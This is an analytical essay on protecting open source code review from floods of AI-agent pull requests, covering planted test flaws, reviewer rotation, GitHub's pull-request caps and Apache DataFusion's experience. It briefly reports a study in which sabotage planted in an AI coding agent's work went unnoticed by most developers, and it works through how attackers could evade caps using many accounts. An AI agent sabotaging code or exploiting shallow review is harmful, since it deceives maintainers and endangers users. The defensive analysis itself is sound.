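In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists look at each breast X-ray, and a third decides if they disagree. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) tested whether the second reader's time would be better spent on planted targets, which they call catch trials. In their laboratory simulation, one person viewed each image instead of two, and the time saved went to extra images that always contained a target. This raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%.

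Planted targets did no better than double reading overall. In the more realistic of two experiments, people searched for fuzzy discs that stood in for tumours. Planted targets increased hits but also nearly tripled false alarms, to about 20%, and sensitivity stayed roughly the same. Chen and Howe therefore don't recommend a clinical trial. Their participants were mostly students, and each experiment had only seven pairs of first readers, so a modest difference in sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.

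Mistaken objections do less harm in code review, but on a project with 100 changes a week, a 20% false-alarm rate would produce about 20 of them, and someone would have to deal with the replies.

A second reader helps most when they notice things the first one misses. In the earlier model, two people who each skim a change for six minutes would together miss 55% of harmful changes if their misses were independent, the same share as one person reading for 12 minutes. Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one searcher misses a target, a second tends to miss it too, while Becker and colleagues describe the research on double reading as mixed. A project that requires two approvals would probably gain most by choosing reviewers with different expertise.

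### Planting flaws in code

A project should plant the kinds of flaw that its reviewers tend to miss and that an attacker might use. Going by the Chromium OS study, missing input checks would be a better choice than functions known to be dangerous, which reviewers there already caught. The flaws should vary, because reviewers may get better at finding only the kinds they see. Some test changes should contain no flaw, to show whether reviewers are just objecting more often.

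*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), an experiment on AI coding agents rather than human reviewers, shows one way to build such tests. Its 30 pull requests add small, plausible features to copies of ten open source projects, and 25 of them contain planted defects. Each defect has an automated check that finds it in the changed code but not in the original. A project could run the same kind of check before every release to make sure the code contains no planted defects.

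The more tests a project plants, the less time reviewers have for each change. One test for every five real changes, the ratio in the first letter-search experiment, would add 20 to the model's 100. The reviewer would have five minutes for each instead of six, and would miss 78% of harmful changes instead of 74%. The tests would need to raise detection by about four percentage points to make up for the lost time. In the two letter-search experiments that reported overall hit rates, planted targets raised them by six to eight points, so the net benefit would be small even if the effect carried over fully to code review. At the airport's rate of about 3%, the tests would take up negligible reviewing time, but so few might not make reviewers expect flaws. Writing convincing flaws also takes time.

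Planted tests also require the maintainers' consent, as the reaction to the "hypocrite commits" study showed. The Linux kernel community's *Researcher Guidelines* allow research on developers only if they have explicitly opted in, and state that developers have not consented to receiving intentionally flawed patches. The guidelines warn that such patches drain developers' time and morale, damage trust and put users at risk.

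Planted changes can still work as a test if reviewers agree to receive them without knowing when. Airport screeners know about the fake images, and Chen and Howe's catch trials made participants more willing to report a target even though they had been told about the trials. A project should also avoid punishing volunteers for misses, since they can leave.

Getting consent from everyone else who reads a public pull request is harder. A user might copy the planted code, or another contributor might spend an evening investigating it. Testing in a private copy of the project avoids this, but reviewers would then know they were being tested. Companies can run these tests more easily because their repositories are often private and their reviewers are employees. In an experiment summarised in RDEL's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?*, 94 of 105 developers missed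 sabotage planted in an agent's work and learned about it only afterwards.

To keep planted flaws out of the real program, someone other than the reviewer should keep a list of the tests, and the project's software should refuse to merge anything on that list. Approving a test would then reveal it instead of merging the code. If the project plants a flaw in a copy of a real contribution, someone should review the clean version afterwards, as screeners do with bags, because finding the planted flaw may have kept the reviewer from looking for a real one.

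The list also prevents an attacker from passing off a discovered backdoor as a test. Reviewers should treat suspicious code as real until someone with the list says otherwise. A suspicious change that isn't on the list may still be dangerous. Buser and colleagues warn of a similar mistake at airports, where screeners may assume that a bag is harmless once the system indicates that it contains no planted image.

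### Rotating reviewers and auditing approval streaks

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that no one handles too many of an agent's pull requests. They also suggest streak audits, in which a second person checks some of the changes after a reviewer has approved many in a row. They tested neither idea, and no open source project appears to have published a trial of either.

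Rotating reviewers could bring in people who haven't grown used to an agent's work and would make it harder for an attacker to rely on one friendly reviewer. But it would also lose some of the familiarity with a file that seemed to help Chromium OS reviewers. Keeping the regular reviewer and rotating a second one preserves that familiarity but takes more time, and a project with only one maintainer can't rotate reviewers.

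A long streak of approvals may just mean that the code is good. If 90% of an agent's changes deserve approval, a perfectly careful reviewer has a 12% chance of approving any given 20 in a row. At 97%, the chance is 54%. If streaks trigger audits, reviewers could also avoid them by objecting to a variable name now and then. Auditors can use streaks to decide where to look, but they can only find out whether the reviewer missed anything by carefully rereading the approved changes.

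Changes in reviewers' writing style might also indicate habituation. In their follow-up study, Yu and colleagues trained a small model to detect habituation from these changes. It scored 0.74 out of 1 on F1, which combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct. It scored 0.59 when it used simpler features of the text. But nobody knows whether the reviewers the model identifies miss more flaws.

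Very fast approvals may be a better reason for an audit than long streaks. According to *Informatics applied to cytology*, US guidelines limit people who screen cervical smears to 100 slides in eight hours and 12.5 an hour. A project could similarly audit a 900-line change that someone approved four minutes after opening it. The reviewer might have read the change elsewhere beforehand, but the project could find that out by asking.

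To find out whether rotation works, several projects could randomly assign planted test changes either to an agent's usual reviewer or to someone new, and compare how many flaws each group caught. Detecting a ten-point improvement would again take about 390 flaws in each group, far more than one project could reasonably ask its volunteers to read.

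## Limits on how much each contributor can submit

Sorting and audits change how reviewers spend their time but don't reduce the number of changes they receive. A project can do that by limiting how many changes each contributor may submit. Some projects had written such limits into their rules before GitHub built a similar one into its site. In a policy quoted by Hora and colleagues, the Kilo Code project, which develops a coding tool, asks people to open no more than three pull requests at a time.

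### How GitHub's cap works

On 17 June 2026, GitHub began letting projects limit how many pull requests one person can have open in a repository at once. The limit applies only to people without write access, so it doesn't restrict a project's own maintainers. Someone who reaches it can't open another until they close one or a maintainer merges or closes one. GitHub said in a post the next day that pull requests an AI agent opens for a person count towards that person's limit.

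Draft pull requests, which the author has marked as unfinished, don't count toward the cap. Maintainers can exempt up to 100 trusted contributors, who may then exceed the cap without gaining permission to change the code. GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* describes these rules alongside an older set of temporary limits, which last from 24 hours to six months. The temporary limits can shut out accounts less than a day old, everyone who hasn't contributed before, or everyone without write access. Unlike those limits, the cap has no end date and leaves the project open to newcomers.

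In August, GitHub extended the cap to organisations, which are accounts that hold several repositories. GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* presents this mainly as a way to avoid configuring each repository separately, but an organisation-wide cap can also be much tighter. According to GitHub's developer documentation, it applies to a person's total open pull requests across all of the organisation's public repositories. In an organisation with 50 public repositories, a cap of three would limit each person to three open pull requests, compared with 150 if each repository had its own cap of three.

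A later change loosened the cap for established contributors. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that since 28 October maintainers have been able to automatically exempt anyone whose account is old enough or who has had enough pull requests merged in the project.

### Open at once or opened per day

A cap on open pull requests is different from a daily limit. How many changes a person can submit under GitHub's cap depends on how quickly maintainers deal with them. The table compares a cap of three with a hypothetical limit of one new pull request a day, for a contributor who always submits as many as the rule allows:

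| Time until maintainers merge or close each one | Cap of three open: submitted in 30 days | Limit of one a day: open at once |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 360 | 1 |
| 3 days | 30 | 3 |
| 30 days | 3 | 30 |

The cap suits a project that is falling behind, because each contributor's submissions slow down when reviewers do. It helps less when maintainers reject bad pull requests quickly, since each rejection lets the contributor submit another. Maintainers in the slop study took a median of about six hours to close the pull requests they rejected.

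Contributors can also close their own pull requests and open new ones, so the cap doesn't strictly limit how many a person submits in a day. An attacker who wants to keep trying variations of one harmful change needs only one open at a time. A daily limit would slow that attacker down, but it would let a long queue build up on a project that takes weeks to respond. A project worried about both repeated attempts and long queues would need both limits.

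### One person with many accounts

The cap applies to accounts, and one person can have several. If each account may have *c* pull requests open and people submit from *A* accounts, then

most pull requests open at once = *c* × *A*

leaving out maintainers and anyone who is exempt. A cap of three allows 30 open pull requests from ten accounts and 300 from a hundred. The project chooses *c* but has little control over *A*.

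The earlier model of a reviewer with 600 minutes a week gives an idea of how much protection this provides. Suppose a project gets 19 ordinary changes in a week, and an attacker wants to add 80 harmless changes and one harmful one. Without a cap, a single account could send all 81, and the reviewer would miss the harmful one 74% of the time. With a cap of three, and assuming that no account refills its places during the week, the result depends on the number of accounts:

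| Attacker's accounts | Changes they can add | Minutes per change | Chance of missing the harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 27 | 26% |
| 5 | 15 | 18 | 41% |
| 10 | 30 | 12 | 54% |
| 27 | 81 | 6 | 74% |

If the attacker had sent only the harmful change, the reviewer would have missed it 22% of the time. The cap therefore removes nearly all the benefit of flooding from one account, but an attacker who uses 27 accounts regains all of it.

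Those 27 accounts might attract attention, especially if all of them were new and each opened exactly three pull requests. Blocking accounts less than a day old would add little, because the attacker could create them the day before. Exempting accounts more than a year old from the limit could make matters worse, because an attacker who has kept or bought one such account could send all 81 changes from it.

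The cap should work better against accidental overload than against a deliberate flood, because most well-meaning people won't create extra accounts to get around a rule. Mike McQuaid, who maintains the package manager Homebrew, told GitHub that enthusiastic users had been sending many pull requests that needed nearly identical review. A cap makes those users choose their best few, which is the change GitHub hopes for.

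### One person in many projects

A contributor can also stay under every project's cap by spreading pull requests across many projects. With a cap of three per project, someone could have 600 open across 200 unrelated projects. GitHub acknowledges that the cap doesn't prevent this and was exploring limits across repositories, but it gave no date.

The malicious campaign that Wiz investigated followed this pattern, so a per-project cap would have stopped few or none of its pull requests.

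GitHub is better placed than any single project to notice such activity, because it can see all of an account's pull requests. But a high total can be legitimate. A developer who changes a popular library might send small fixes to 100 projects that depend on it, and their maintainers may welcome them. A platform-wide limit would have to allow for this, perhaps by slowing an account's submissions only after several projects had rejected its work.

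### Apache DataFusion in late 2026

Apache DataFusion is an open source query engine that other data systems use to search and combine data. Andrew Lamb, one of its maintainers, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) that it had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. He writes that the number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500 in all.

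After a public discussion, DataFusion's maintainers capped contributors without write access at three open pull requests. They added an instruction to the project's AI policy asking agents to submit only with meaningful human oversight, and began closing unsupervised submissions faster. They also wrote a script to identify prolific authors who were probably putting little effort into each change. If such an author ignored review comments or replied with clearly unedited agent output, the maintainers closed the pull request.

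Automated tests had become another bottleneck. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts DataFusion, used to have enough computing capacity to start tests within a minute or two, but on some days in the autumn tests took more than seven hours to start. The maintainers moved the tests for outside contributions to contributors' own copies of the project, where they use the contributors' GitHub allowance, and the wait fell to minutes.

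That was the clearest success. But contributors control their own copies and could alter the instructions that determine which tests GitHub runs, so a project that relies on such tests should run its own before merging.

The number of open pull requests was still climbing when Lamb wrote on 1 December. It might have risen faster without the cap, so this doesn't prove that the cap failed. But a cap can't offset a large enough increase in contributors. As a made-up example, suppose 90 outsiders have one open pull request each and another ten have ten each, for a total of 190. A cap of three per person cuts the total to 120. If the number of contributors then triples in the same proportions, the total rises to 360, even with everyone obeying the cap.

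Lamb also describes a problem that no per-person limit would have caught. Different authors sent a series of small patches to the same part of the query planner. Each patch handled one special case and led to new bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped the series and are working on a general design instead.

Lamb's observations about approvals are more worrying for security than the growing queue. Maintainers increasingly seem to approve pull requests only because a coding agent has approved them. Lamb has started rereading approved changes before anyone merges them, and asks for revisions much more often. In one case, revisions cut a change from more than 1,200 lines to 191. This is one maintainer's impression, and it concerns poor code rather than attacks, but it is an unusually direct report of review becoming shallower as volume grows.

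The flood has also led Lamb, who used to put newcomers first, to give priority to people who use the software or have contributed before. In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) writes that it often took weeks to get back to established members of the community, partly because of the stream of new pull requests and partly because of a personal habit of starting too many things at once. Lamb recognises that the new priority makes it harder for newcomers to build a record, but expects motivated people to find a way.

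### Why newcomers' changes were merged less often

Afroz and colleagues estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors, meaning people who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project, was 18.18% lower in relative terms in 2025 than their statistical model predicted. This implies that maintainers merged roughly 41% of these contributors' pull requests, compared with a predicted rate of roughly 50%.

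Extra volume can explain only part of the drop in the merge rate. One-time contributors sent 5.84% more pull requests than the model predicted, about 25 a week across all 294 projects. If the model had predicted 1,000 pull requests and 500 merges, and another 58 arrived and none were merged, the merge rate would fall from 50% to 47%, still well above 41%. Most of the drop must therefore involve pull requests that would have arrived anyway. Either their quality fell, perhaps because AI wrote more of them, or maintainers became stricter or had less time for them.

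Afroz and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart because they didn't record which contributors used AI or how good their code was. They note that GitHub's growth and wider shifts in who contributes could also have played a part. They checked their method by pretending the change had happened in January 2024. They found no false effect for pull requests overall, which supports the method, but they report no such check for one-time contributors alone. GitHub's cap can't be responsible, since the data end in December 2025.

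The cap would have done little about people who send a project only one pull request, since they never reach the limit of three. Of the roughly 520 extra pull requests a week that the study found, nearly 500 came from people who contributed more than once, and some of those people presumably had write access, which exempts them. The cap affects only people without write access who have several pull requests open in one project.

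### Invitation-only and closed projects

Projects that need a firmer limit can restrict who may submit. In February 2026, GitHub added two settings for this (*New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). A project can accept pull requests only from people it has chosen as collaborators, or it can turn pull requests off completely. Turning them off also hides existing ones, so the public can no longer read the discussion of earlier changes.

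Several projects no longer accept pull requests from outsiders. PocketBase, a database tool, takes them only from existing collaborators and describes the restriction as temporary, according to its policy in Hora and colleagues' study. Flue and tldraw, which MacManus counts among the top AI-native open source projects, refuse outside pull requests and prefer to have their own agents write the code. Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, is less strict and requires contributors to get an idea approved before they send code. This saves maintainers from reading long submissions for unwanted features.

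People who can't open a pull request may open an issue instead. GitHub now lets projects restrict issue creation to people with write access, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). In August, GitHub extended the permission to trusted helpers who sort issues but can't change code (*Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026). A project that restricts both pull requests and issues needs another way for users to report bugs, or its maintainers may not learn of a flaw until someone exploits it.

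Closing a project to outsiders amounts to choosing *A* in the formula for the cap. Strangers can no longer send reviewers any pull requests, so creating new accounts doesn't help an attacker. An attacker would need a collaborator's account or a position of trust like the one the xz attacker earned. The large share of extra pull requests from repeat contributors suggests that collaborators can also overload each other with agents' work.

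Some of the harm from closing a project takes longer to appear. A user who has found and fixed a security flaw may keep the fix in a private copy if there is nowhere to send it. Afroz and colleagues warn that the project also loses future maintainers, and they compare closing it to defending a website from a denial-of-service attack by switching off the server.

### Making each submission cost something

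Extra accounts defeat the cap because they cost almost nothing to create. If an account costs *k* to set up and each submission costs *d*, an attacker who makes *N* submissions from *A* accounts pays

total cost = *kA* + *dN*

Identity checks raise *k*, which makes a cap harder to evade. A cost per submission raises *d*, and the attacker can't avoid it by spreading the same submissions over more accounts.

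Projects could require more effort for each submission. Afroz and colleagues suggest asking contributors why a change is needed, how the code works and what alternatives they considered. These questions should be easy for someone who has worked on the problem and tedious for someone sending changes to fifty projects. In their survey, 67% of practitioners thought their projects were likely to require contributors to show that they understand a change, and 62% favoured checks on contributors' intentions or permission before review. But agents can also answer questions, and Afroz and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how soon agents will get past such checks. Maintainers would also have to read the answers, which takes some of the time the questions are meant to save.

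A project could also require a $5 deposit with each pull request and return it unless the change was obviously careless. Someone who sent 500 worthless changes would lose $2,500, which would probably stop people from submitting them in bulk. The attacker in the earlier example would deposit $405 for 81 changes and get nearly all of it back, because the 80 harmless ones would be good enough to earn a refund. Even losing the full amount would hardly matter to someone prepared to spend years on a backdoor.

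The deposit would be a bigger obstacle for a student who has little money, has no suitable bank card, or fears that a tired maintainer will misjudge the change. The project would also need someone to handle payments and settle disputes, and contributors might suspect it of rejecting changes to keep the money.

GitHub could instead reduce what people gain from mass submissions. It shows contributors' pictures on project pages and their daily activity on their profiles, and Neil points out that recruiters use these signals to find and screen candidates. If profiles gave credit only for merged changes, people would gain less from sending hundreds of poor ones. This wouldn't deter attackers, but it could give reviewers more time to catch them.

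### Testing the cap

The published evidence for GitHub's cap is mostly testimonials. GitHub's June post quotes maintainers of three projects, including Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, who says the cap has "helped us want to review pull requests again". Renewed willingness to review could well improve security, but GitHub chose the quotations and published them a day after launch. The post gives no figures on queues, reviewing time or missed flaws before and after a project adopted the cap.

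No independent before-and-after study seems to exist either. The closest case is DataFusion, but its maintainers changed several things at once while the number of new contributors was rising. Outside researchers can't easily tell which projects have a cap or when they introduced it, because only a repository's administrators can view the setting, according to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository interactions*. A good study would need help from GitHub or the projects.

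A staggered trial would work well here because contributions keep growing, and a before-and-after comparison would mix the cap's effect with that growth. Suppose 40 projects agree to take part for nine months. All start without a cap, and researchers divide them at random into eight groups of five. Each month from the second on, another group introduces a cap of three, until all have it in the ninth. Researchers can compare projects that have the cap with those still waiting for it in the same month. Because every project eventually gets the cap, overloaded maintainers should be easier to recruit.

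The researchers would measure workload by recording how many pull requests each reviewer handles, how long they spend reading, and how long contributors wait. To measure missed defects, each project could plant 20 flawed changes over the nine months, with the consent and safeguards such tests require. The 800 planted flaws, split about evenly between months with and without a cap, would be roughly enough to detect a fall in the miss rate from 50% to 40%. The trial would need more planted flaws if the cap worked much better in some projects than in others.

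A limit could reduce maintainers' reviewing load without reducing the share of flaws they miss, for example if they use the hours saved to write code or answer security reports. Researchers should count unread flawed changes separately from rejected ones, because an unread change may still get merged later.

The trial should also track how many newcomers get a reply, how many have a change merged and how many return. A rise in new accounts after a project introduces the cap might mean that people are evading it.

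Contributors who reach the cap in one project may also send their changes to another that doesn't have it yet. That would increase the load there and make the cap look more effective than it is. Researchers could reduce the problem by choosing projects with few contributors in common. Tracking capped contributors' activity elsewhere on GitHub would help them estimate how much of the load had moved.
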